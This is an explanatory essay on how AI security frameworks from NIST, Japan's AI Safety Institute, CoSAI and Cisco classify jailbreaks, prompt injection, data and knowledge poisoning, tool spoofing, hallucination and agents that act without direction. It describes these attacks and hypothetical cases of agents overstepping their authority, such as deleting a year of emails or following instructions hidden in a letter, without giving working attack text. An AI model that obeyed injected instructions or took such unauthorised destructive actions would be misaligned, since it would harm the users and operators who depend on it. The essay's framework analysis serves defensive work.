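# How AI security frameworks separate security from safety

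## What safety and security mean, and which AI failures are disputed

AI security frameworks are documents that classify the ways an artificial intelligence (AI) system can fail or be attacked, so that people who build, buy or regulate these systems know what to guard against. Standards bodies, governments, companies and industry groups publish them. Few people would dispute that these documents should cover the theft of a model or tampering with its training data. The dispute is over failures in which the model's own output or actions cause the harm. Some frameworks treat these as security problems, and others classify them as safety problems, which have their own specialists, rules and budgets.

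Security, in its narrow sense, means protecting a system, its data and its functions against unauthorised access, use or change. Safety means avoiding harm to people, property or the environment from what a system does, whether or not anyone attacked it. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) observed in *The SEMA referential framework*, a paper on protecting critical infrastructure, that the meaning of both words varies considerably with context. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each have a single word for both.

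### The separation in nuclear energy

Older fields, such as nuclear energy, distinguished safety from security long before AI did. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets standards for the civil use of nuclear technology, defines both terms in its glossary. IAEA (2022) defines nuclear safety as running a plant under proper conditions, preventing accidents and limiting their consequences, to protect workers, the public and the environment from undue radiation risks. It defines nuclear security as preventing, detecting and responding to criminal or intentional unauthorised acts that involve nuclear material or the places that hold it.

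The two groups of specialists therefore plan for different events, listed in the IAEA's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010). Safety engineers prepare for earthquakes, floods, broken pipes, power cuts and operators who follow the wrong procedure. Security planners prepare for thieves and saboteurs, who act deliberately and try to get around whatever protection they find.

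Treaties developed along the same division. The Convention on Nuclear Safety and a joint convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste cover safety, while the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and a convention against nuclear terrorism cover security. The IAEA's safety standards came from four programmes, each with its own terminology. Its security guidance began with a 1975 document on physical protection and got its own series only in 2006. In some countries, according to IAEA staff, the regulator and licence holders handle safety, while security may also involve a separate authority, the security forces, intelligence agencies and ministries.

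The IAEA glossary says, however, that there is "not an exact distinction" between the two words. It ties security to intentional acts, but safety covers harm from radiation "whatever the cause", so an attack on a reactor that releases radiation falls under both. Much of the argument over AI involves the same overlap between a term defined by intent and one defined by harm.

Safety and security measures can help or hinder each other. A reactor's containment structure holds radioactive material in after an accident and also shields the reactor from an assault. But barriers that slow down intruders can also slow down staff who are responding to a fault or trying to get out. Partly for such reasons, two expert groups that advise the IAEA recommended closer integration of safety and security in 2023. *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, their report, acknowledges that people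 had mostly worked on the two separately, and it calls for one integrated culture and a common process for writing standards.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security has a more specific vocabulary than nuclear security, and traditionally protects three properties. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read information. Integrity means that only people with permission can create or change it. For a whole system, integrity means that the system performs its intended function without unauthorised manipulation. Availability means that people with a right to the information or service can get it when they need it. A stranger would violate confidentiality by reading a bank customer's balance, integrity by altering it, and availability by taking the bank's website offline.

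*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) bases its definition of AI security on these three properties, which apply to AI without much difficulty. Training data, chat logs and the operator's hidden instructions to a model all need confidentiality. Integrity can be interpreted more broadly. If a chatbot's intended function includes refusing certain requests, then a user who gets round the refusal has damaged the system's integrity. A chatbot that invents facts is also failing to perform its intended function, and only the words "unauthorised manipulation" exclude that failure from the definition. A framework that loosens this wording even slightly would cover many more failures.

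*Definitions*, a set of course slides on computer security by Sans, instead distinguishes security from safety by the system's inputs. It treats safety as correctness, meaning that reasonable inputs should give reasonable outputs. Security requires reasonable outputs even for unreasonable inputs, because an attacker is choosing them.

A security taxonomy is an organised list of attacks, weaknesses or failures. Designers use it to check that they have considered every known kind of problem, and testers use it to plan their tests. Analysts label incidents with its categories so that organisations can tell whether they suffered the same kind of incident, and buyers can write it into contracts. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet argue that clarifying ambiguous terms early in design saves time and makes the coverage of risks more complete. A team that works from the list may never look for failures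 that are not on it. But if the list includes every kind of failure, specialists in network intrusion become responsible for problems such as a chatbot being rude.

### The four disputed matters

A jailbreak is input that a user gives a model to make it produce something its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. A teenager who talks a homework assistant into explaining how to build a bomb has jailbroken it.

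Harmful outputs can also appear without any such effort. For example, a retailer's chatbot might answer an ordinary complaint about a late parcel with a slur. Content safety is the usual name for preventing harmful, abusive, false or otherwise unwanted output.

Hallucination is false or invented model output presented as fact. Qi and colleagues mention lawyers who cited nonexistent court cases from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The lawyers had asked a legitimate question and trusted the reply.

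Misaligned agent behaviour is harmful or unauthorised action that an AI agent takes when neither its operator nor an attacker directed it to. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks through software tools, such as an email account or a file store, rather than only answering questions. For example, an agent asked to tidy an inbox might delete a year of correspondence, including contracts. This may satisfy the literal request, since an empty inbox is tidy.

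All four failures resemble security problems in some respects but not in others. In a jailbreak, a person works against the developer's limits but may steal nothing and leave the system running as before. The agent in the inbox destroys data as thoroughly as an intruder would, but nobody has broken in. Slurs and invented court cases usually involve no attacker or damaged system, but an attacker can provoke both on purpose.

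People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. The operator is the business that puts the model into a product, often a different company from the developer that trained it. Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and any documents as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell commands from other content. The injection is direct when the user supplies the text, for instance to make a shop's chatbot ignore the shop's rules on discounts. It is indirect when the text is in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. The victim of indirect injection is usually the user. For example, she asks her assistant to summarize her email, and a stranger's message changes what the assistant does next.

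A jailbreak gets around a prohibition, while a prompt injection overrides the operator's instructions and may produce inoffensive text. The two overlap when a user's direct injection also unlocks forbidden content, and writers disagree on the labels. Lin and colleagues' main example of prompt injection is an attacker who gets a model past its safety filters, which many people would call a jailbreak. Stamos (2026), in *AI Safety Part I*, slides for a Stanford course, puts jailbreaks and prompt injection under AI security, along with model theft and the poisoning of training data. He uses "AI safety" as the umbrella term for every effort to stop AI from causing harm, so a jailbreak that leads to harm concerns both safety and security.

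### Three ways of drawing the line

When the line is drawn by cause, a matter counts as security if an adversary caused it. Nuclear security tends to use this test, and Lin and colleagues apply it to AI. They class wrong medical advice that stems from gaps in the training data as a safety failure, and manipulation by an attacker as a security failure. The test requires knowing what somebody intended. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Safety and Security*, a short review that draws on aviation and other industries, Karanikas (2018) argues that the person must have intended the outcome and not merely the action, because many accidents involve deliberate actions that later proved to be wrong. Even when the intention is clear, an institution may not classify the case by it. Karanikas finds it strange that the crash of Germanwings flight 9525 was investigated as a safety event, although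 the co-pilot caused it deliberately. Chatbot users who provoke a model out of curiosity or for fun, and wish nobody any harm, are harder to classify.

One way to separate security from safety is by what is harmed. A problem counts as security if it harms the AI system or its data, and as safety if it harms people or the outside world. Qi and colleagues describe the traditional aims of the two fields in roughly these terms. Under this distinction, an attack can begin as a security failure and end as a safety failure, as when someone takes control of a self-driving car and the car hits a pedestrian. But it can be hard to say where the system ends. If an agent with access to an inbox deletes emails, it is unclear whether those emails were part of the system or the outside world.

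Some writers use both tests. The SEMA framework is named after its two distinctions, system versus environment and malicious versus accidental. In Karanikas's summary, security risks are malicious, come from the environment and may affect the system, while safety risks are accidental, arise in the system and may affect the environment. He objects that attackers can also be inside a system, like the two bodyguards who assassinated Indira Gandhi in 1984, and that the environment can set off a safety event, as it did at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011. AI failures routinely mix these categories. The bomb-building answer is malicious in origin but would injure people outside the system, and the emptied inbox is an accident but the damage is to data.

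When the line is drawn by remedy, a problem counts as security if people can report, reproduce and fix it as a discrete flaw, regardless of motive or victim. Software security usually works this way. An outsider reports a fault, and the vendor's engineers reproduce it and release a patch. Language models often fit this process badly. A model can refuse a request one day and give a forbidden answer to the same request the next, and training that blocks one wording may leave many others open.

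These tests can disagree about a single event. Suppose that a customer asks a shop's chatbot where her parcel is, and the reply contains the name, address and order history of a different customer. By cause, this is not a security matter, because she asked an innocent question and nobody attacked anything. By object, it is one, because data in the shop's keeping reached a person with no right to see it. (One could answer that the other customer suffered the harm, not the database. Anyone who uses this line has to decide whether data counts separately from the person it describes.)

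If failures are classified by their remedy, engineers have to find the cause before anyone can say whether this is a security or a safety failure. They may find that the chatbot looks up orders without checking whether they belong to the person asking, a discrete flaw that engineers can reproduce at will and fix in an afternoon. Or they may find that the model memorized the record during training and repeats it once in many thousands of conversations. In that case, no single line of code can be corrected, and under this test the problem goes to whoever retrains or filters the model.

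Suppose instead that a fraudster deliberately coaxed the same record out of the chatbot. The event would now be a security matter when classified by cause, as it already was when classified by object. Its classification by remedy would not change, because the fraudster's motive doesn't affect whether the engineers can patch the fault.

The label has practical effects. It can determine which team is responsible for fixing the leak: the security team; the trust and safety team, which handles abuse of a product and harmful content on it; or the responsible AI team, which handles fairness, reliability, transparency and harm from the company's AI systems. Stamos traces such divisions to separate communities, with security people asking how someone could hack a system and trust and safety people asking how someone is misusing it. An outside researcher who finds the leak may earn a bounty, a cash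 reward for reporting a flaw, only if the company's rules class it as a security flaw. A law that makes companies report security incidents to an authority may or may not cover a leak that involved no attacker, and legislators can impose accuracy and cybersecurity as separate duties. An insurer that sold the shop cover against intruders may decline to pay for a record that the chatbot gave to an ordinary customer.

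## "Safe" and "secure and resilient" in the NIST and ISO definitions

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that develops measurements, tests and standards, published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) as a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI systems. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Three bear directly on the dispute over security: "valid and reliable", "safe", and "secure and resilient". The other four concern accountability and transparency, whether people can explain and interpret the system, privacy, and fairness. NIST has also put the chapter on these characteristics online as *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), with a notice that it is revising the framework.

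NIST borrowed much of its wording from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish technical standards.

### Valid, safe, secure and resilient

NIST treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the other characteristics. It takes its definition of validity from ISO 9000:2015, under which a system is valid if objective evidence confirms that it meets the requirements for "a specific intended use". Its definitions of reliability and accuracy come from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Accuracy, which NIST says contributes to validity, is closeness to the true values or to values that people accept as true.

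A safe system does not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. This definition, also from ISO/IEC TS 5723, doesn't mention attackers or intentions. Whether a system meets it depends largely on who defines the conditions. A developer who assumes cooperative users could call a system safe even if a hostile user can easily get dangerous instructions out of it.

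NIST defines a secure system as one that maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. It cites no ISO source for this definition, which is close to the traditional definition of computer security. It does cite ISO/IEC TS 5723 for its definition of a resilient system as one that can withstand unexpected adverse events or unexpected changes in its environment or use, or can keep functioning and "degrade safely and gracefully" when necessary.

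NIST says that security includes resilience but also covers protocols to avoid, protect against, respond to or recover from attacks. Adverse events need not involve an attacker, so, oddly, a chatbot that a flood can take offline is to that extent less secure, just as it would be if a saboteur could do the same. In a nuclear plant, safety engineers are responsible for protecting against floods.

### Where the disputed failures fall

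Hallucination falls most naturally under validity, since an invented court case is not close to any true value. But validity depends on the intended use, so an invented case fails the requirements of a legal research tool but may meet those of a tool for novelists. NIST also describes "inaccurate but secure" systems as undesirable, which implies that it does not think false output alone makes a system insecure.

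NIST deals with a case similar to hallucination under safety, although one could argue that hallucination is a security problem because it shows a lack of resilience. On that argument, a question nobody foresaw is an unexpected use, and a model that answers with made-up information has not withstood it. NIST's instructions for evaluating safety, however, require that a system can fail safely, "particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits".

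Jailbreaks are easier to classify as security failures. NIST extends resilience to "unexpected or adversarial use (or abuse or misuse) of the model or data". A jailbreak is adversarial use, so a model that fails to withstand one is not resilient. Because security includes resilience, the model is not fully secure either, even if the user stole nothing.

This reading rests on one sentence and may be too broad. Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot for a convincing fake email from a bank, and the chatbot writes one. He has misused the model without bypassing any safeguard. If every such misuse counts against resilience, then "secure and resilient" also covers much of content safety. The common security concerns NIST lists are narrower: data poisoning, theft of models and training data, and adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a model err.

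Harmful outputs that nobody provoked don't all fall under the same NIST characteristic. Bomb-making instructions endanger life, so they make a system unsafe however the user obtained them. A slur from a retailer's chatbot is harder to fit under "safe" unless distress counts as damage to health. It may fit better under NIST's fairness characteristic, which concerns harmful bias and discrimination.

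The agent that deletes a year of its owner's emails, including contracts, has arguably damaged property. NIST's safety advice fits this case well because it recommends real-time monitoring and the ability to shut down or modify systems that deviate from their intended function. Whether the agent also breached security depends on what its owner authorised. The emails are no longer available to her, but she gave the agent access to the inbox herself. To call the deletion a security breach, one would have to argue that her permission to tidy the inbox did not cover deleting emails.

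### The twelve risks in the Generative AI Profile

In July 2024 NIST applied the framework to generative AI in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile. The profile's list of twelve risks has separate entries for confabulation, dangerous or hateful content, and information security.

NIST uses the word "confabulation" for hallucination. Some commenters had objected that "hallucination" attributes a human trait to a machine. NIST calls confabulation a natural result of how generative models work. The models predict the next word from statistical patterns in their training data, and a likely continuation may be false. NIST gives the example of a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment.

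NIST's 2024 profile divides information security into two parts. Generative AI can help attackers find vulnerabilities, write malware and send phishing messages, and it is also a new target for them. The second part includes prompt injection and data poisoning, along with the availability of the system and the integrity and confidentiality of its code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The profile does not list model outputs among the things to protect. In 2023 NIST had also mentioned security concerns about "output data", which could have supported a strained argument that false output lacks integrity. The 2024 wording gives that argument less support.

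NIST covers jailbreaking under dangerous content and defines it as manipulating prompts to circumvent output controls. This placement separates jailbreaking from prompt injection, although NIST adds that prompts that bypass restrictions also matter for information security.

After each risk, NIST lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI that the risk is relevant to. The table shows these listings for six of the twelve risks and three of the seven characteristics.

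| Risk in the profile | Valid and reliable | Safe | Secure and resilient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information | No | Yes | No |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | No | Yes | No |
| Data privacy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information security | Yes | Yes | Yes |

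NIST therefore treats confabulation as a matter of validity and safety but not of security. It classifies jailbreaks less consistently. Jailbreaking a model to get hateful speech raises a concern under "secure and resilient", but using the same trick to get a recipe for a nerve agent falls under the entry on chemical weapons, which NIST connects with safety and explainability but not with security. NIST doesn't explain these choices, and they don't support strong conclusions, but they suggest that it thought mainly about the content of the output and less about how the user got it.

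The profile has no entry for an agent that acts harmfully on its own. Its closest entry covers how people relate to AI systems, such as trusting a system too much or becoming emotionally attached to it. NIST limited the list to risks that already had empirical evidence, and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. US agencies did not give agent misbehaviour its own incident category until 2026.

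In a footnote, NIST suggests that organisations could further sort the risks into malfunction, misuse by humans, and risks to society or the environment. This is close to separating security from safety by cause. Confabulation and dangerous recommendations would be malfunctions, while information security would come under misuse. Data privacy appears in all three groups. Jailbreaking is again hard to place, because it involves misuse by a human, but NIST discusses it together with the dangerous content that the footnote treats as malfunction.

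### NIST's guidance on attacks and misuse

NIST has written other documents specifically about adversaries. NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. MeriTalk, a news outlet covering US government technology, quotes its warning about attacks on AI systems' "security, privacy, and safety", so safety here is one of the things an attacker can damage. A draft NIST guide on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products, covers deliberate misuse of them to harm public safety or national security. Its examples include weapons development, cyberattacks and sexual abuse imagery, and the model itself could be working correctly in all of these cases.

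The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's general guide to managing cybersecurity risk, to AI. It is where one would most expect NIST to settle what counts as cybersecurity. The profile has three areas. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems that an organisation brings into its own operations, "Defend" covers using AI for cyber defence, and "Thwart" covers withstanding attacks that use AI. The profile leaves the broader responsible use of AI to the 2023 framework.

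Megas and colleagues neither include nor expressly exclude model errors without an attacker when they describe this scope. The "Secure" area seems to leave little room for such errors because it concerns cybersecurity challenges. Its examples include AI that balances loads on a power grid, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. Tampering with the grid's model would clearly belong in this area. The consequences could be as bad if the model simply miscalculated demand, but it is hard to call that mistake a cybersecurity challenge.

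"Defend" more readily covers such errors, since it includes understanding the difficulties of relying on AI in defensive work. A security tool that reports an intrusion that never happened, or misses a real one, creates such a difficulty even if nobody has tampered with it. The error would matter to cybersecurity because the model was doing security work, unlike a similar error in a recipe app.

NIST has not finished the profile. It took comments until 30 January 2026 and had planned to publish a fuller public draft that year. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026) report in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* that the need for a consistent AI taxonomy came up at a workshop in January. NIST says on the project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, that it is still reviewing the comments. The page now uses "SI" instead of "AI".

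### The scope of the Japanese list of attacks

*Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (second edition, 2026), from Japan's government-backed AI Safety Institute, is more explicit about what it leaves out. It covers attacks that interfere with a model's training or operation, or that exploit or tamper with its inputs and outputs. It excludes the theft of a model through a flaw in a network device. The institute acknowledges that the target of such a theft is an AI model, but the method is a conventional attack. It assumes that organisations also need measures against conventional attacks, but the document does not cover them.

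The institute sorts twelve types of attack by their effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Its list includes jailbreaks but omits a crime that almost everyone would call a security matter. It puts "Safeguard Bypass" under integrity, with prompt injection as one of the methods that cause it, which follows the broader reading of integrity that counts refusals as part of a model's intended function. NIST instead discussed jailbreaking as a way of obtaining dangerous content.

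False output also comes under integrity, as "Model Malfunction", but only when an attack causes it. For example, an attacker might plant false material in the documents that a model consults, and the model would then repeat it to users. AISI Japan calls this knowledge poisoning. If the model makes up the same falsehood without an attack, the list doesn't cover it. The institute also considers the consequences of attacks for people, such as traffic accidents caused by automated driving.

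### Separate failures or overlapping properties

The Japanese list separates events by whether there was an attack and what method the attacker used. The characteristics in NIST's framework are instead properties that a system should have, and a single failure can breach several of them.

The false patient summary in NIST's example might leave out a penicillin allergy. If the model made the mistake on its own, the hospital's system was inaccurate and, for this patient, unsafe. If the model was following an instruction to omit allergies, which a stranger had hidden in a scanned letter, the system also failed on security, although the summary and the danger to the patient are the same.

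NIST expects organisations to evaluate a system's validity and reliability, its safety, and its security and resilience under three separate items of its framework, which a company could give to different teams. But the safety item calls for metrics that reflect reliability and robustness, so the safety team would need some of the same tests as the team responsible for validity. NIST also warns that dealing with the characteristics one at a time will not make a system trustworthy, and it recommends managing AI risks together with cybersecurity and privacy risks.

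This approach is useful because it lets the hospital record everything that went wrong with the summary without first deciding whether it was a safety or a security failure. But "safe" applies so widely that it does little to distinguish one risk from another. NIST connects nine of the first eleven risks in the Generative AI Profile with safety (all except harmful bias and intellectual property) and only three with security. A hospital that follows NIST's guidance would still have to decide for itself who investigates the missing allergy, and do so before anyone had found the hidden instruction in the letter.

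## Two opposite scopes: the Coalition for Secure AI and Cisco's framework

Groups that write AI security guidance differ on which failures to cover. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, chose in 2024 to leave out hallucination and harmful content. Cisco, a networking and security company that helped found the coalition, published a framework in December 2025 that covers both.

### What the coalition's charter covers

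The coalition launched in July 2024 as a project of OASIS Open, an international consortium for standards and open-source software. Its main sponsors were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, Intel and PayPal, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Giants Form Open Source AI Security Group* (2024). OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Cisco and several smaller companies were also founding members. By 2026 the coalition had more than 45 partner organisations.

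CoSAI describes its scope in its charter as "broad by design". It covers building, integrating, deploying and operating AI systems securely, with the aim of reducing security risks specific to AI. The examples include model theft, training data poisoning, prompt injection, "scaled abuse prevention" and several ways of extracting private information from a model. One of these is membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

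The charter also lists topics that the founders did not expect to cover: misinformation, hallucinations, hateful or abusive content, bias, generating malware and phishing text, and anything else in content safety. When Cisco announced the launch on its blog, it repeated the list of security risks but did not mention the exclusions.

Most of the risks on the first list involve an attacker who acts against an AI system or its data. The charter therefore covers a risk only if it comes from an attack and the target is an AI system or its data. Hallucinations are out of scope because no one has attacked anything. A phishing email written by a chatbot is also excluded, since the criminal harms the recipient, not the chatbot.

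Scaled abuse prevention, which the charter doesn't define, is harder to fit into this scheme. Suppose a fraudster opens a thousand accounts with an AI service and uses them to write phishing emails. Finding and closing the accounts would presumably count as scaled abuse prevention, which is in scope, while training the model to refuse to write the emails would be content safety, which is out of scope. The same engineers might work on both, using the same logs.

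### Reasons for a narrow scope

The only reason CoSAI gives for the exclusions is a general wish to avoid duplicating the work of groups such as the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum. There is still a good case for the exclusions.

One argument for limiting the coalition's scope to security is expertise. A founding workstream set out to extend SLSA, a scheme for recording how software is built, to AI models. People who are good at this work know about cryptographic signatures and build records, but they have no special knowledge of whether a joke about a religious minority is hateful or a summary of a patient's records is medically sound. Any rules they wrote on such questions would probably be poor, and other companies might follow them anyway because of the coalition members' reputations.

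Security claims are also easier to test. If a developer claims that nobody has altered a model since its release, every buyer can check the signature and get the same answer. The result of a test for hateful content depends on the definition of "hateful", the language and country, and the prompts the tester tries. Not all security claims can be verified, because no test can show that a large set of training data contains no poison. But testers can usually agree on what counts as a successful theft or injection.

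Getting competitors to agree is also difficult. Every member loses if thieves can steal models, but the companies have different policies on what their chatbots may say about sex, politics or violence. According to CoSAI, each sponsor has one vote on the board that approves official documents, so a common definition of hateful content could require some sponsors to vote against their own product rules. CoSAI's *Addressing what's next in securing enterprise AI* (2026) acknowledges that vendors rarely agree even on AI security.

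These arguments are much weaker for malware and phishing, which are within security engineers' expertise. An engineer can test whether a program is malicious more easily than whether a remark is hateful. The coalition also has a workstream on preparing defenders for the offensive abilities of AI models, so its members already study attacks that use AI. But the charter excludes the task of stopping a model from helping the attacker. Perhaps the founders did not want a committee to limit what their models would write, but the charter doesn't explain the exclusion.

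Because the coalition's scope is narrow, a company that relies on its guidance alone, such as a small retailer, could follow all of it and still have no plan for a chatbot that invents a refund policy. The list of exclusions at least shows the company that it needs other guidance for this.

### Where a jailbreak falls

The charter does not name jailbreaks. They are in scope if "prompt injection" includes any prompt that overrides a model's rules, which is how Lin and colleagues use the term. But a jailbreak usually produces the kind of content the charter leaves out, such as hate speech or working malware.

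One way to reconcile the two lists is to separate a jailbreak's method from its result. Getting past the model's safeguards would be a security matter, and the coalition could advise on how to detect and prevent it. Somebody else would decide which content the safeguards should block. A jailbreak that extracts training data would then be in scope for both its method and its result, while one that produces a slur would be in scope only for its method.

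This reading fits CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a guide for security teams handling AI incidents. It lists jailbreaking separately from prompt injection and gives the example of a user whose creative prompts make a chatbot produce unethical or harmful content. So by October 2025 the coalition was treating a jailbreak as a security incident even if it produced only text.

### Whether the scope has widened

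The incident guide covers much more than jailbreaks. But a statement in its last pages, headed "CoSAI Focus", again puts content safety outside the project's scope. The table compares seven of the guide's incident types with the exclusions in that statement.

| Incident type in the guide | The guide's example | Excluded topic that it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | Creative prompts make a chatbot produce harmful content | None by name |
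| Abuse generation | Harmless prompts get profane replies | Hateful or abusive content |
| Rogue agentic AI | An agent closes a curtain when the user says "thanks" | Safety |
| Malicious code generation | A criminal gets malware that changes form to avoid detection | Malware generation |
| Phishing content generation | A criminal gets flawless phishing emails | Phishing generation |
| Hallucination exploitation | Somebody spreads a model's invented data in public forums | Hallucinations, misinformation |
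| Regional or cultural bias | Users in different cultures get different outputs | Bias detection |

The entries on abuse generation and rogue agentic AI don't require an attacker. The hallucination entry covers only cases where someone exploits the falsehood, so it would exclude the lawyers who trusted ChatGPT's invented court cases. The curtain example is ambiguous because the guide doesn't explain why the agent acted. If an earlier message from a stranger had contained a hidden instruction to close the curtain at the word "thanks", this would be an indirect prompt injection. A responder would have to find out whether that had happened before choosing between the entries on indirect prompt injection and rogue agentic AI.

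The guide's instructions for responders still assume an attack. Under the guide, responders confirm that an event is a security incident and then classify it by "AI attack categories", the same list that includes profane replies to harmless prompts. The six sample playbooks, or step-by-step response plans, deal with poisoned data, prompt injection, false memories that attackers plant in a model's records, and the abuse of cloud credentials. None covers biased output or an agent that misbehaves on its own. All five case studies are also about attacks.

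Other parts of the advice do extend to content safety. CoSAI recommends inspecting a model's outputs for toxic content, bias and hallucinations, and running bias tests before a system goes back into service after an incident. Yet the coalition's scope statement, which had grown since 2024, excludes safety by name, along with ethics, fairness, explainability, consumer privacy and deepfakes, although it calls all of these important. The most likely explanation is that the editors described what responders would face in practice, and the coalition then attached its standard scope statement.

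The coalition has added a fourth workstream, on secure design for agentic systems. CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* (2025) argues that incident response needs new methods because AI is becoming more autonomous, to the point where agents can work without human supervision. CoSAI (2026) lists later publications on agents' identities and access rights and on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software tools.

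Much of this helps whether or not there is an attacker. An email agent without permission to delete messages cannot empty an inbox, whether a fraudster tells it to or it makes a mistake. The coalition can therefore reduce the harm from misaligned agents without declaring misalignment in scope. The title of one of its 2026 posts, *Treat Your Agent Like an Insider Threat*, comes close to making the agent itself the attacker. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026) gives autonomous action as one reason the usual division of duties between a cloud provider and its customer no longer works well.

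In practice, the coalition has clearly widened its coverage to jailbreaks and, to a large extent, agents. It still doesn't cover hallucination that nobody exploits, except as something to look for in logs. That could change, since the coalition's technical steering committee was joined in its second year by OWASP, a software security group whose list of risks for language model applications includes misinformation.

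### Cisco's definitions and its case for one taxonomy

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) treats security and safety as two parts of one subject. It defines AI security as ensuring accountability for AI and protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity. The report adds accountability to the traditional three properties because agents act with permissions that people delegate to them, so people must be able to audit and control what the agents do.

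They define AI safety as helping to ensure that AI systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly and transparently, and in line with human values. This definition covers more than avoiding harm. For example, a loan-scoring model that nobody could explain would fall short on transparency even if all its decisions were correct.

Cisco combines security and safety mainly because attackers already combine them. In its example, an attacker uses prompt injection to get past content filters while also stealing proprietary training data. If a company kept separate lists for security and safety, the trust and safety team might record the forbidden content while the security team recorded the theft, and it could take days for anyone to connect the two.

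A combined list is also useful for testing. Chang and colleagues recommend checking whether each method of jailbreaking can produce each type of harmful content. The framework has five kinds of jailbreak and 25 kinds of content, so there are 125 combinations to test. If the lists were separate, a security team with only the attacks would not know which outputs to look for, and a content team might test only with ordinary requests.

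Cisco also argues that existing frameworks leave companies to piece together partial guidance. In a table in the report, Cisco rates its own framework and four alternatives on seven dimensions, and only its own gets a "yes" on all of them. The table gives OWASP a "no" for content safety, although Cisco's earlier taxonomy matched hallucinations with OWASP's entry on misinformation.

Their last reason is a common language for reporting incidents within and between organisations. That depends on stable labels, but technique 1.3 is "Multi-Agent Prompt Injection" in the report's main text and "Goal Manipulation" in its appendix. Two companies that exchanged incident reports citing techniques by number could therefore misunderstand each other.

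### How the taxonomy works

The taxonomy has four levels. The top level contains 19 objectives, which are attackers' goals. The second contains 40 techniques, the methods attackers use to pursue those goals, and the third contains 112 subtechniques, which are variants of the methods. The lowest level consists of procedures, the exact steps and tools in a real attack. Cisco does not list these because they are numerous and change too quickly.

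The scheme works best for impersonation, where an analyst can record the attacker's goal, method and chosen variant. Objective 3 covers attackers who disguise themselves, and one of its subtechniques is "Trusted Agent Spoofing". In Cisco's example, an attacker registers a malicious tool under the same name as a company's legitimate database tool and gives it a higher priority. Agents that try to query the database connect to the attacker's tool, which can copy the data or change the queries.

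Hate speech is the ninth subtechnique of "Harmful Content", the only technique under objective 15, "Harmful / Misleading / Inaccurate Content". If a user jailbroke the model to get the hate speech, the incident is also classified under objective 2, "Jailbreak", with one of five subtechniques to identify how the user got past the safeguards.

Suppose the retailer's chatbot answers a complaint about a late parcel with a slur. Only the hate speech label applies. Chang and colleagues accept that harmful outputs are "not necessarily the result of adversarial attacks", but the label is still a subtechnique, meaning a variant of an attacker's method, and this case involves no attacker.

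Hallucination is the nineteenth subtechnique under the same objective, labelled "Integrity: Hallucinations / Misinformation". The word "integrity" could mislead a security specialist, because here it refers to content that spreads falsehoods, undermines trust or gives unauthorised professional advice, whereas in Cisco's definition of AI security it refers to protecting the system itself. The invented court cases would get the hallucination label and perhaps also the one for unauthorised legal advice.

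The main text of Cisco's framework puts the 25 types of harmful content in a safety taxonomy, separate from the taxonomy of attacks. The appendix lists all 25 as subtechniques of objective 15 and counts them in the framework's total of 112 subtechniques. More than a fifth of the framework's attack variants are therefore kinds of output that a model can also produce without being attacked.

Cisco's earlier taxonomy largely avoided this problem by tagging each entry as Security, Safety, Privacy or Relevancy. It tagged hate speech as Safety, malicious software as Security, and hallucinations and off-topic answers as Relevancy. Its entry on leaks of personal data covered both accidental leaks and those caused by manipulation, so it would have included the chatbot that gave one customer another customer's address. The tags were not always sensible, since Relevancy also included attacks that run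 up a company's bill by misusing its model. The taxonomy also linked hate speech to OWASP's entry on prompt injection, which suggests that a model produces hate speech only when someone provokes it.

### Attacker objectives and failures without an attacker

An analyst can file a failure that has no attacker under a taxonomy of attackers' objectives. The hospital could record each false summary under "Hallucinations / Misinformation" and see whether the number was rising. The shared label is also defensible on practical grounds, because some attackers want false or hateful output, and a filter that catches a slur works the same way whoever caused it. Chang and colleagues considered how feasible detection was when they chose their content types.

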